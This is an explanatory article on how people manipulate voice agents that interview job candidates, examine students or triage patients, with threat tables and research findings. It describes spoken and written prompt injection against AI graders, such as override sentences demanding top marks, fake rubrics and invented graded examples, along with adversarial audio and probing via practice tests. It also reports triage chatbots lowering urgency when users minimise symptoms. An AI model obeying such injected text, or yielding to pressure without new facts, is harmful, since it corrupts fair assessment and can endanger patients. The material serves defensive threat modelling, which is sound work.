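# Adversarial manipulation of voice agents that interview, examine or triage people

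## How a spoken assessment agent works and where it is used

An assessment agent is a voice system that questions a person and either produces a judgement about them or supplies the material for one. Employers use these agents for first-round job interviews, a few teachers have tried them in oral exams, and clinics use them on phone lines where patients describe their symptoms. Each agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a sequence of words. The agent's output affects who gets the job, who passes the course or who speaks to a nurse that day.

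The agent gets almost all its information through a microphone that the person being assessed controls. It can also pick up other people in the room or on the line. How much any of them can influence the result depends on how the system turns sound into a judgement, which varies considerably between systems.

Spoken assessment involves two roles. The interviewer speaks, listens and picks the next question. The grader turns the recording or transcript into a score, verdict or priority level. One model may fill both roles, or a model may interview and a human grade.

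### From microphone to decision

Suppose the agent asks a candidate why she left her last job, and she answers that the night shifts clashed with her classes. Her phone or laptop turns the answer into a series of numbers by measuring the air pressure at the microphone thousands of times a second (8,000 on a traditional phone line, 16,000 or more in most internet calls). Software on the device usually then suppresses steady noise and cancels the echo of the agent's own voice. Next, a codec, which compresses audio for a call or a file, discards detail that listeners would hardly miss. A traditional phone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which is why "f" and "s" are easy to confuse over the phone. Opus, the usual codec for calls in a web browser, can keep a much wider range.

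The agent also has to work out when the speaker has finished. It can wait for silence, or estimate from the words so far whether the sentence is complete. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the end of a speaker's turn from the "commitment boundary", the moment when the system turns a provisional reading of someone's speech into a stored fact, a plan or a request it can carry out. The two moments need not coincide. If a patient says she has no fever, pauses, and then adds that she did feel hot last night, a system that committed during the pause may already have recorded that she has no fever.

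A cascaded system uses speech recognition to turn the speech into text, then gives only the text to a language model. An audio language model instead takes in the sound directly. Its audio encoder converts short slices of the recording into lists of numbers, which the model can process much as it processes words.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a cascaded system that the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions uses in the Philippines under the name Anna AI. A recogniser for Filipino-accented English turns each answer into text. A language model with extra training on thousands of proprietary interviews picks the next question or a follow-up, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The delay averages between 0.4 and 1.8 seconds. The system inserts the job description into the model's input again at every turn, and separate guardrails block content that is off-topic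 or breaks the rules. The system archives every utterance with its text and a timestamp.

Grading happens after the interview, without the pressure of a live conversation. At this firm, a human recruiter receives the transcript, the recording and the candidate's result on a standardised test of language and analytical skills. The recruiter rates the interview on a three-point scale, writes a short justification and decides whether the candidate is good enough for an offer.

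### Words only, or sound as well

A transcript loses most sounds that are not words. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) measured this loss with VoxParity, a benchmark of 183 call scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same and only the sound changes, such as when someone coaches the caller in the background or a medical monitor beeps. Mangla's cascaded system, which used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, dropped 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. In 150 further calls, where the important detail was in the delivery, the hesitations or the speaker, the transcripts included none of the added filler words or repetitions.

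A faked sob cannot sway a language model that receives only words, but a grader who has only the transcript will usually find no sign of someone whispering answers. A plain transcript also does not mark who spoke, so in the rare case that a second voice is transcribed, its words are counted as the caller's. A "sentiment" reading may not help, because the speech-recognition vendors Mangla checked compute theirs from the transcript.

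An audio language model takes in tone, pace, noise and other people's voices as well as the speaker's words. This extra information helps on some tasks. On *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual listening benchmark, the audio model Qwen3-Omni-Flash was on average 8.69 percentage points less accurate when given the transcript instead of the recording.

It would be natural to conclude that the two designs behave quite differently under attack. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a reason for doubt. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the right answer to some task. Write I(A;Y) for the mutual information between A and Y, which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. What the sound adds to the words is then

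I(A;Y) − I(T;Y).

For a factual question this surplus is close to zero, so Billa predicted that a model given the recording and a model given the transcript would give the same answers, including the same mistakes. To make the comparison fair, Billa compared each audio model with a cascade, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to the same language model that the audio model contains. One audio model, Ultravox, agreed with its cascade at 0.93 when sorting news stories by topic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found the literal words of the transcript in the model's internal layers, and showed by erasing them that the model depended on them. However, Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade much less.

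Those audio models are old by now, but Mangla's results from September 2026 point the same way. Of 23 current systems that could take either sound or text, only 11 changed their actions with the sound more than the words-only system did. They often detected the sound but went ahead regardless. All four leading systems identified a medical monitor beeping in the background of a call about a utility disconnection, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold that the rules for vulnerable customers require. Most of these recordings are synthetic speech, and people rated only a minority of them, though listeners identified the intended cue 78% of the time.

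A buyer who reads "audio language model" on a data sheet still does not know what information the system uses to make its judgement. Mixed designs add to the confusion. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes three options: a chained pipeline, a single model that interprets and answers speech, and a design called GPT-Live, which can listen while it talks but passes the reasoning to a separate backend. If that backend is a text workflow the developer already had, the model talking to the candidate takes in her tone of voice, but the component that scores her may receive only her words. Mangla counts any product that forwards a transcript to a text model for its actions as a cascade, whatever its maker calls it. Security reviewers can apply the same rule by tracing what reaches the component that picks the score.

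Xu and colleagues point out that a cascade's intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate, provided someone can observe them, whereas a single model's decisions are less visible. Cascades can also cope better with noise. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Billa's strongest cascade lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy at judging sentiment, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, working from the audio, lost 10.2.

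### Why the input can steer the model

Unlike ordinary programs, which can keep their instructions apart from the data they work on, a language model receives the operator's instructions, the interview question and the candidate's answer as one sequence, and it computes what should come next from the whole. Developers label which part comes from whom and train the model to give the operator's part more authority, but this learned behavior can fail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces the failures to how the model internally represents who is speaking. The model mistakes a passage from a low-ranking source for one from a high-ranking source, and the degree of this confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds. In a spoken injection, the model treats audible words as an instruction when it should treat them as an answer.

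Assessment makes it harder to separate instructions from answers, because the interviewer has to follow some of what a candidate says. A candidate may fairly ask it to repeat a question, slow down or explain a word. The grader should never treat anything in an answer as an instruction, so its task is easier to state and test.

The speaker labels in a transcript may be guesses. When Jabarian and Henkel analysed their transcripts, they had a language model mark each line as the interviewer's or the candidate's, judging from context where the speaker was unclear. They used these labels only for research, not in hiring. But a grading system that labelled lines the same way might mark a candidate's lines as the interviewer's if the candidate talked like an interviewer.

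An attacker can also manipulate a voice agent without adding any words, by using an adversarial perturbation. This is a change to a recording, computed to alter a model's output while leaving the speech sounding much the same to a human listener. It works because models add up many small contributions. Five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second is 80,000 numbers. The simplest possible model would multiply each number by either +1 or −1 and add up the results to get a score. Shifting every sample by one ten-thousandth of full volume, always in the direction that raises the score, would increase the total by 80,000 × 0.0001 = 8, as much as if eight samples had jumped from silence to full volume. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically changes the score by 0.0001 × √80,000, or about 0.03. The computed change therefore has nearly 300 times the effect of equally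 quiet noise. Real models are much more complicated, but for very small changes they often behave enough like a simple sum for this arithmetic to be a fair guide.

A shift in a speech system's internal numbers matters only when it changes a choice, and speech systems constantly choose between words. These choices can go wrong without an attacker. In one of Billa's test questions, the recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both the cascade and the audio model answered New York instead of Toronto, the correct answer. Losing a single "not" can similarly distort an answer about work experience or chest pain.

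### Job interviews

The best evidence on live use comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, July 2026 version) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or a voice agent. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to get a job offer. More of them started the job and stayed in it, and those hired were no less productive.

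The 12% is a relative increase. In the 2025 version, 9.73% of applicants in the agent's group got an offer, against 8.70% in the recruiters' group. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines. A third group could choose between the agent and a recruiter, and 78% chose the agent. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes the productivity result as narrower than the findings on offers and retention. One of the two economists took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

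The human decision gives some protection against manipulation. When the agent had conducted the interview, recruiters put less weight on it and more on the language test, so a candidate who persuaded the agent would still have had to pass the test. Yet the recruiters also gave the agent's candidates higher interview scores than the candidates they had interviewed themselves, and 43 recruiters handled 90% of all the applications. They had the recordings, but Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes most final decisions as resting on AI-generated transcripts. A recruiter who reads only the transcript sees the answer as speech recognition transcribed it. Relying on the transcript is tempting because reviewing the agent's interviews took about twice as long, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

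Jabarian and Henkel list manipulation among the operational risks, in the mild form of applicants who parrot buzzwords or read from a script, but their experiment was not designed to measure it. Technical problems affected 7% of the agent's interviews, so a garbled or broken-off call would not stand out as a possible attack.

Some employers leave the grading to a model as well. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI grader each scored the same 1,019 applicants for technology jobs. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting career success a year later, and the share of women was over ten percentage points higher on shortlists drawn from them. Results like these give employers a good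 reason to rely on AI scores, which also gives applicants more reason to manipulate them. Recruiters tended to let their impression of the first answer affect how they scored the rest, while the AI tool scored each answer more independently, so one doctored answer might raise an AI score less than a recruiter's.

It is hard to say how common voice interviews are. Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of US firms use AI somewhere in recruitment, but those estimates include résumé screening and many other uses.

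### Oral exams and spoken language tests

There is less evidence from education. Machine scoring of spoken English is decades old. Pearson's Versant tests began as phone calls in which a computer played prompts and scored the replies, and the Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept for admission, also uses software to score speaking. Such tests have mostly used prompts written in advance. Examiners that choose the next question based on the student's last answer are newer, and an instructor at New York University has run a final exam with one. Educational and hiring assessments overlap, since PSG's recruiters rated each interview on four things, including English proficiency.

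Such an examiner is easy to build. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports on research interviews in German, some of them by voice, which ran on OpenAI's GPT Realtime model and a commercial call-management service. The voice sessions lasted 8.3 minutes on average. The researchers kept transcripts with timestamps and speaker labels, but stored no audio. This is a sensible way to protect privacy in a survey, but it would be a problem in an exam, because nobody could listen to the answers again if a student appealed or a teacher suspected that somebody else had answered.

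### Medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In the live services of 2026, voice agents mostly do the step before triage. They ask why the patient is calling, take down details and decide where the call goes. Duke Cancer Institute is extending one from a pilot to the nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina sites, Hughes (2026) reported on December 3 in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. The agent collects intake information and filters out requests that are not clinical. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%, according to the physician Yusuf Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*.

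Nurses still assess the symptoms of the patients who reach them. But the filter already judges the patient, and its judgement may be the decisive one for a caller who the agent thinks has a scheduling question. Yesil gives the example of a low-grade fever, which sounds minor but can signal a life-threatening infection in someone on chemotherapy. Yesil also warns that a drop in calls to nurses doesn't prove that clinical decisions are safer.

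Other services divide the work similarly. UC San Diego Health's *First of its kind AI voice tool redefines GI procedure prep* describes a tool that identifies which patients need a nurse before a procedure. Nurses then make the follow-up calls. The software firm Infermedica sells an agent that gathers preliminary symptoms before a nurse does the triage. In the company's own announcement, *When AI picks up*, Orzechowski (2025) says the agent saves up to four minutes of nurse time per call.

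Medical phone agents handle a large volume of calls, though most are probably not triage. Pennic (2026) reported in *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents* that Vocca, which sells phone agents to medical practices, handles over a million calls a month for 15,000 practitioners. Such agents book appointments, pass on requests and take information from patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* describes a phone system with the same range of tasks, which one practice switched on in March 2026.

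### Where someone can change the judgement

- In the room or on the line, by adding a voice, replacing one, or playing a prepared recording into the call.
- At the speech recogniser or audio encoder, where an altered sound can become a different word.
- At the interviewer, which may ask an easier question, or skip one, because of what it has just heard.
- In the transcript, which can lose a second voice or credit words to the wrong speaker.
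- At the grader, if it takes part of an answer as an instruction.
- At the pass mark or routing rule, where a small change in score is enough for anyone close to the line.
- At the human reviewer, who may have little time and only the text.

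## Working out who would manipulate the agent and what they would gain

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they have to work with and how much harm an attack would cause. Without one, a security team tends to test the attacks it has read about instead of those its own candidates, students or callers would try. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a set of questions for developers who must comply with the EU's AI Act. The questions cover who the internal and external attackers are, how severe and likely each risk is, and how often the developers revisit these ratings. Much of the research on voice attacks assumes that the attacker is somebody other than the user, which makes it an awkward starting point for a threat model of these agents.

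### The user is the likely attacker

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a third-party attacker. For example, a user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting without knowing that someone has tampered with the recording. The attacker knows the model's weights but cannot see or change the user's request, so the tampering has to work whatever the user asks. The user must also not notice it.

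A job candidate has neither of those two handicaps. She hears each question before she answers it, and she supplies all the audio. She is also the user, so she doesn't have to hide the attack from one. The employer and the other applicants have something to lose, but none of them is on the call. Chen and colleagues likewise note that an attacker who is also the user has little need for stealth in a jailbreak, which is an attempt to make a model break its safety rules.

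The candidate may still have to hide the manipulation from whoever checks the interview afterwards. A recruiter who reads only the transcript could notice strange words, but one who plays the recording could also notice strange noises.

Her control is limited too, because a codec and a network lie between her and the model, she cannot edit the operator's instructions, and she probably doesn't know the weights. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her situation. In one of its scenarios, an agent screens interviews and the attacker wants a strong recommendation whatever the candidate said. The attacker has white-box access and sends finished audio through a codec, with no further interaction. That suits a recorded interview with set questions, but a candidate who plays a prepared file in a live interview cannot respond to a follow-up. In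 both studies the attacker knows more about the model than most candidates would, so the success rates are not a direct measure of a candidate's chances.

Other people still belong in the threat model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists threats to the evaluation of written grant applications, where the applicant is also a likely attacker. Applicants may exploit the model's known quirks or hide instructions in the document. On the operator's side, an insider may alter scores afterwards, someone may deploy the wrong model or rubric, the model may receive a filtered version of the submission, or a hosting company may read confidential material. In a voice system, noise suppression or speech recognition can filter an answer without anyone intending it. Suppliers also gain access to the calls. According to NHS North East London's *Virtual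 (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026), doctors' practices connect an AI receptionist by diverting or transferring their phone number to the supplier or its telephone carrier.

### What an attacker might want

The obvious goal is a higher score, but its value depends on the pass mark. *CoMAI* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a text-based AI interviewer for university admissions on 55 people, with a pass mark of 70. The main version gave an average score of about 62, with a standard deviation of about 19. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of the candidates would fall within ten points below the mark, and a ten-point increase would change the result only for them. Another AI interviewer in the same comparison passed all 55, so nobody would have needed to manipulate it to pass.

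A candidate may also want easier questions. In *CoMAI*, earlier scores influence the difficulty of later questions, so a candidate facing a system like this could deliberately answer the first few badly. This takes no technical skill, but it helps the candidate only if the final score ignores difficulty. *CoMAI*'s final report breaks results down by difficulty, which should discourage this tactic if someone reads the breakdown.

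Someone who wants the questions or the rubric may not care about passing. A person who collects questions to sell can fail repeatedly, so fear of losing the job won't deter them. There is already demand for shortcuts. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, describe how the test company Pearson collected memorised essay templates and traced every one to a test-preparation website or a test takers' forum.

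Where places are limited, an attacker may want another candidate to fail. This usually requires access to the other person's call, which a housemate might have. A defence can make the attack easier. *CoMAI*'s security component screens each answer and can respond to a suspected attack by issuing a warning, giving a minimum score or ending the interview. In a voice version, a bystander could get the candidate penalised by saying something that sounds like an injection. The speech recognisers described earlier usually omitted second voices, but an audio language model might well detect them.

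The last goal is to pass an identity check so that a stand-in can take the assessment. The answers may then be genuine but not the candidate's own. United Nations University's *The New Arms Race* covers such impersonation alongside live coaching through hidden earpieces.

General security tests can miss the goal that matters most here, which is getting a better score. *Aegis* (2026) uses a language model to play a hostile caller with five aims: getting past authentication, extracting private data, gaining powers the caller should not have, corrupting records and wasting resources. The first two resemble faking an identity and leaking a rubric, but none of the five is getting a better score. An employer whose vendor has passed this kind of test should still ask whether it included attempts to raise a score.

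### What the attacker has to work with

**Attempts.** Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If tries were independent, an attack that works 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time. Real tries rarely are, since the same trick may keep failing for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than 67%. A candidate might get only one interview per vacancy but meet the same vendor's agent at several employers. A student may be allowed to resit, and a caller to a clinic can hang up and redial at once. Each turn of a conversation is also a new opportunity, which is why *Aegis* gives its attacker repeated conversations, each with a maximum number of turns.

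Practice sessions let an attacker test manipulations in private. Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic* says the company offers three practice tests scored by the English test's official scoring engine. These help honest students, but they also provide lawful black-box access to the engine, because a test taker can submit an answer, see the score, change something and try again. An attacker can learn little from three tests, but unlimited sessions with finely graded scores could support an automated search for weaknesses.

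**Knowledge of the model.** If the operator uses a model with downloadable weights, anyone who learns its name has white-box access to it. If the model is commercial, an attacker can often rent it and experiment, though without the operator's instructions or rubric. Vendors who advertise which model they use should assume that attackers know it.

A test may have people review the answers to some questions but not others. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says that both a human and an AI mark the content of answers for seven of the test's 22 question types. A threat model should record who checks the answers to each type of question, because a well-informed attacker will concentrate on the types that nobody checks. It should also record whether that person listens to the answer or only reads it.

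### Triage errors harm people in both directions

In an interview or exam, the person being assessed nearly always wants a higher score. Some callers to a triage line exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner, while others play them down. *MedDialBench* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose difficult patients, cites research in which patients exaggerated or invented symptoms in 15–50% of clinical assessments, depending on the context. It also cites findings that 60–81% of patients reported withholding relevant information. Neither range is specific to phone triage.

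For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 senior doctors in South Africa. One described patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair, then moved to an ordinary chair as soon as the nurse had triaged them. This can save a patient many hours. At one hospital, a doctor estimated that urgent patients waited about six hours, while non-urgent ones often waited more than 16. But a patient who insists on being seen may be right. A doctor also recalled a young patient with abdominal cramps whom staff had triaged as non-urgent. The patient gave up waiting, went to another doctor and was dead on arrival back at the hospital that same day.

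Patients can also push the agent in the other direction, towards a less urgent rating. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots in about 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots repeatedly chose the right urgency level at first, then lowered it when users minimised their symptoms without giving any new clinical facts. Real patients may minimise their symptoms because they are afraid, short of money or unable to miss work.

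A third party can have a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on written cases, some of which mentioned that family or friends had made light of the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors could defend either of two urgency levels, the chatbot's recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time with such a comment and 3.3% without. The comments had no significant effect in clear cases. Of the 40 shifts in total, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the comments did not consistently lower the recommended urgency. Most of the shifted recommendations were still clinically acceptable.

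A bad phone line can lower a caller's priority without any attacker, for instance by cutting off the second half of a sentence. Models also make mistakes on clean input. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of questions about breathing problems, three recent models rated 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk cases as less urgent than they should have. A test of manipulation needs to measure these errors first and then count only the additional errors the attack causes.

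According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, giving a patient too low a triage priority delays the recognition of life-threatening illness, while too high a priority diverts scarce staff and adds to crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

Suppose a phone line sends each caller either straight to a nurse or to a routine queue. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to show the method. Out of 1,000 callers, 50 are truly urgent, and a tenth of the other 950 pass as urgent by exaggerating. Harm is measured in arbitrary units.

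| What goes wrong | Callers (assumed) | Cost per caller (assumed) | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A routine caller exaggerates and reaches the nurse at once | 95 | 2 | 190 |
| A relative or a bad line makes an urgent caller sound routine | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| A new check for exaggeration disbelieves an urgent caller | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Moving three callers down the queue does more harm here than 95 callers moving themselves up it. A check that caught every exaggerator would prevent 190 units of harm, but if it also wrongly flagged two urgent callers as exaggerating, it would cause 200, and the clinic would be better off without it.

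With the same costs, the line should send a caller to the nurse whenever the chance p that she is truly urgent is above about 2%. Sending her to the nurse has an expected cost of 2(1 − p), and sending her to the routine queue has an expected cost of 100p, so the nurse is the better choice when p is above 2/102. Callers can easily fool a line that follows this rule by exaggerating, but on these numbers a higher threshold would raise the expected cost.

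The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions. When nurses are already overloaded, each exaggerator may delay someone who is really ill. If the harm assigned to each exaggeration rises from 2 to 4, the first row's total becomes 380, which is more than the second row's. Clinical staff should therefore choose these figures for both busy and quiet periods.

### Where preparation ends and manipulation begins

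Candidates are supposed to prepare, and everyone tries to make a good impression. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) separates actions by their causal effects into improvement, which changes the quality the assessor cares about, and gaming, which changes only the signs by which the assessor judges that quality. For example, speaking English every day for a month improves a person's English, while memorising a paragraph that fits any question mostly improves their score.

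Hughes and Clesham treat gaming as a spectrum, because both the misrepresentation and the intent vary. Some test takers fake a British accent or speak like a robot because they were wrongly told that the scoring software prefers it, and they are not trying to cheat. Even experts disagree about where the line falls. Two human raters who judged 1,000 spoken responses agreed on 823. Pearson set its automatic detector cautiously and reports that the detector flagged none of the spoken responses that both raters had cleared. From 2022, a response above the detector's threshold scored zero.

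Interviews have a similar grey area. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidate*, a field study of real applicants, finds that the design of an AI interview can raise or lower either honest or deceptive impression management. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, job seekers are more likely to exaggerate when they know an AI will evaluate their recorded answers, and AI rating systems can't detect the exaggeration.

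For security purposes it helps to ask how a trick works. A lie about work experience can fool a human interviewer too, so the remedy is the old one of checking references. A memorised template deserves whatever credit its original content earns. An attack on the agent depends on a failure of the machine: it obeys an answer, mishears altered audio or accepts the wrong speaker. Voiding a session makes sense only for this last group, and only with good evidence of intent. Some cases remain hard:

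- A nervous candidate says "please ignore my last answer". The words resemble a spoken injection, but she is only correcting herself. The interviewer should let her try again, and the operator needs a rule about which answer counts.
- A candidate with a speech impairment uses software that makes her voice clearer. In most job interviews this removes an irrelevant obstacle. In a pronunciation test it replaces the skill under assessment. She needs to know the rule in advance and have a way to declare the software.
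- A daughter answers for her father. In an exam this is cheating. On a triage line it may be the only way to get an accurate history, even though she could also understate his pain.
- A patient has learned which words get an urgent appointment. Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026), in *Choreographing Triage*, observed this at English doctors' practices that used online request forms. Patients described using phrases such as "complex patient", and doctors became wary of taking alarming descriptions at face value. Some patients did it because they feared getting lost in the system. The words alone do not reveal whether the need is real, so an agent should pass the call on without penalising the caller.

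### A threat table for three services

The table applies this analysis to three invented services. In the interview, a cascaded system conducts a live first round for a customer service job, and a recruiter decides from the transcript. In the exam, an audio language model grades students and adapts the difficulty, and staff replay a recording only if someone appeals. On the triage line, a cascaded system sends callers to a nurse or to a routine queue. The ratings are judgements for these examples. An operator should make its own and revisit them whenever it changes the model, the pass mark or access to practice sessions.

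| Service | Who, and what they want | What they have to work with | Who might notice | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | A candidate wants a better recommendation | One live session, plus the same vendor's agent at other employers | The recruiter, if odd words reach the transcript | Medium | Medium |
| Interview | A question seller wants the questions and rubric | Many throwaway applications, and no need to pass | Staff who compare applications | Medium | Medium |
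| Interview | A housemate wants the candidate to fail | A few seconds of speech near the microphone | Only someone who plays the recording | Low | High for that candidate |
| Exam | A student wants a pass | Practice sessions, resits and perhaps a downloadable copy of the model | Probably nobody, since students who pass do not appeal | Medium | High |
| Exam | A student wants easier questions | Deliberate mistakes early on | Staff who compare the score with the difficulty | Medium | Low if difficulty counts towards the score |
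| Exam | A stand-in wants to pass as the student | Real knowledge of the subject, and perhaps a synthetic voice | A teacher who knows the student's voice | Medium | High |
| Triage line | A caller wants to be seen sooner | Unlimited redialling and a list of alarming symptoms | The nurse, soon after picking up | High | Low, but higher when nurses are overloaded |
| Triage line | A patient or relative wants to avoid hospital | Reassuring words, with no technical skill | Nobody, if the call never reaches a nurse | Medium | Very high |
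| Triage line | No attacker: a bad line or a recognition error loses a symptom | Nothing | Only staff who audit routine calls | Medium | Very high |
| All three | An insider or supplier wants to change a result | Direct access to scores, rubrics or call routing | An auditor with separate records | Low | High |

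## Spoken words that change a question or a score

Spoken injection is the simplest attack on an assessment agent and needs no equipment. The speaker may disguise the words as an instruction to the interviewer or grader, or as information about how to score. Noise suppression and codecs don't protect against this attack because they are designed to preserve ordinary speech.

Spoken injection takes four main forms:

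- A direct command tells the grader what score to give, or tells the interviewer to skip a topic.
- A false claim misleads the model about the task or the speaker. A candidate might assert that the employer has relaxed the requirements, or that she works for the vendor and is running a test.
- Gradual steering spreads the pressure over several turns, none of which looks like an attack. A candidate might get the interviewer to agree to a flattering summary of her experience and then build on it.
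- A second voice speaks underneath the main answer. It may belong to a bystander or come from a recording.

Most of the evidence concerns commands and false claims in written work, but it still matters for voice agents because the grader in a cascaded system also reads text.

### One phrase for every candidate

Before today's language models, Raina, Gales and Knill (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, looked for a single phrase that would raise any candidate's score in a test of spoken English. They treated the use of such a phrase as candidate malpractice and assumed black-box access to the grader. The deep-learning graders they studied scored the transcript directly, without the hand-designed measures of fluency or grammar used by earlier software.

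Such a grader predicts a score from a transcript and does not follow instructions. A phrase therefore has to exploit an accidental pattern the grader has learned, and it need not make sense to a person. Raina and colleagues added their phrase to the speech recogniser's output. A real candidate would have had to pronounce it clearly enough for the recogniser to transcribe it correctly.

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) applied the same idea to language models that judge written text. Its phrases are one to four words long. Several are strings of rare words of praise, and others are close to nonsense. They don't need to contain a command, so a filter that searches answers for commands could miss them, but a recruiter reading the transcript would probably find them odd.

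Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, cite evidence that model judges are much easier to manipulate when they score each text separately than when they compare two texts. Interview and exam graders usually use the more vulnerable method, scoring each candidate separately against a rubric.

### Commands and false rubrics in written answers

A modern automated grader can follow instructions, so an attacker can ask it for a better score. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues tried this in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), using 100 randomly chosen essays by Estonian ninth-graders. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded each essay on nine criteria, in nine separate runs, worth up to 27 points in total. The researchers then added one sentence to the end of each essay, claiming to override the grading instructions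 and demanding top marks.

Every essay's score rose, by between 2 and 16 points and by 6.43 on average. GPT-4.1's normal scores averaged about 17.8 across the whole year group, which left roughly 9.2 points to gain. If the sample was typical, one sentence added about 70% of the available points.

Karjus and colleagues describe this as a small investigation, not a systematic test. Their grading prompt had no protection, and they expect that a human marker would probably notice the sentence. But they suggest, as one option for real exams, pairing a human marker with a machine and bringing in a moderator only when the two disagree widely. Estonia's upper-secondary exam already averages two human scores and calls a third marker if they differ by more than 30%. The average gain of 6.43 points is 24% of the scale. If a paired system used a similar threshold and the human marker overlooked the sentence,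 a gain of that size could pass without review and add about three points to the final mark.

In a broader test in June 2026, *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker, much like a real exam candidate, does not know the model, the rubric or the questions, so the same added text has to work across all of them. They tested 30 questions in four subjects, with 100 real student answers to each, and used five language models as graders. The average attack success rate was 56.9%, counting any rise in score as a success.

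The added text took three forms. The first was a set of five short passages, written by hand to announce a new rubric, declare any answer correct, swap in a trivial question, demand full marks, or cast the grader as a lenient teacher. The second was an attack written by another language model, which revised it over several rounds based on how it changed the scores on practice questions. The third was a set of 32 invented examples of graded work, placed before the real answer. All of them had full marks and admiring comments, including one in which the student's answer was blank.

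Hand-written attacks on one grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, raised scores in 84% to 91% of attempts, depending on the question set. Hand-written and automatically revised attacks each worked less than 10% of the time on another grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was more vulnerable to the invented examples, which contain no instruction that a model could recognise and refuse.

Automatically revised text was often weaker than simple hand-written text. Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, which was only a number, so the attacking model could not tell why its last attempt failed. A company that sells practice tests would therefore give an attacker more useful information by returning detailed comments on each answer than by returning only a score.

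Attack success rates can mislead unless they are reported with the size of the score change. Graders vary from run to run, so a score may rise by chance. Li and colleagues graded each answer five times to limit this, but they still counted a tiny increase as a success. In one condition, attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 18.2% of the time while the average score rose by only 1.6% of the scale. Maloyan and Namiot required a change of at least two points, but on a scoring task they counted falls as well as rises. To judge whether candidates can cheat, an examiner needs to know the share of answers whose scores rose enough to matter.

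### What a warning to the grader achieves

The cheapest defence is to warn the grader in its own instructions. Li and colleagues tested four versions:

1. Before the answer, the prompt marks where the student's words begin and end, and tells the grader to treat everything between the markers as untrusted material.
2. After the answer, the prompt lists common tricks, such as fake rubrics and claims of authority, and tells the grader to disregard them.
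3. At the end, the prompt repeats that only the official rubric counts and that the score must stay within the permitted range.
4. The prompt combines all three.

On average, these warnings made the hand-written attacks and the invented examples succeed less often, and changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%. But attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time against most graders other than Claude.

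Some evidence suggests that a warning should come first. The researchers examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it produces its output, in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The warning before the answer cut attention on an injected command by 54.5%, compared with about 28% for the list of tricks and about 32% for the closing reminder. A warning that comes first can shape how the model processes the answer, whereas a later one has to correct processing that has already begun. However, attention is only a rough guide to behaviour, and these results come from a single model.

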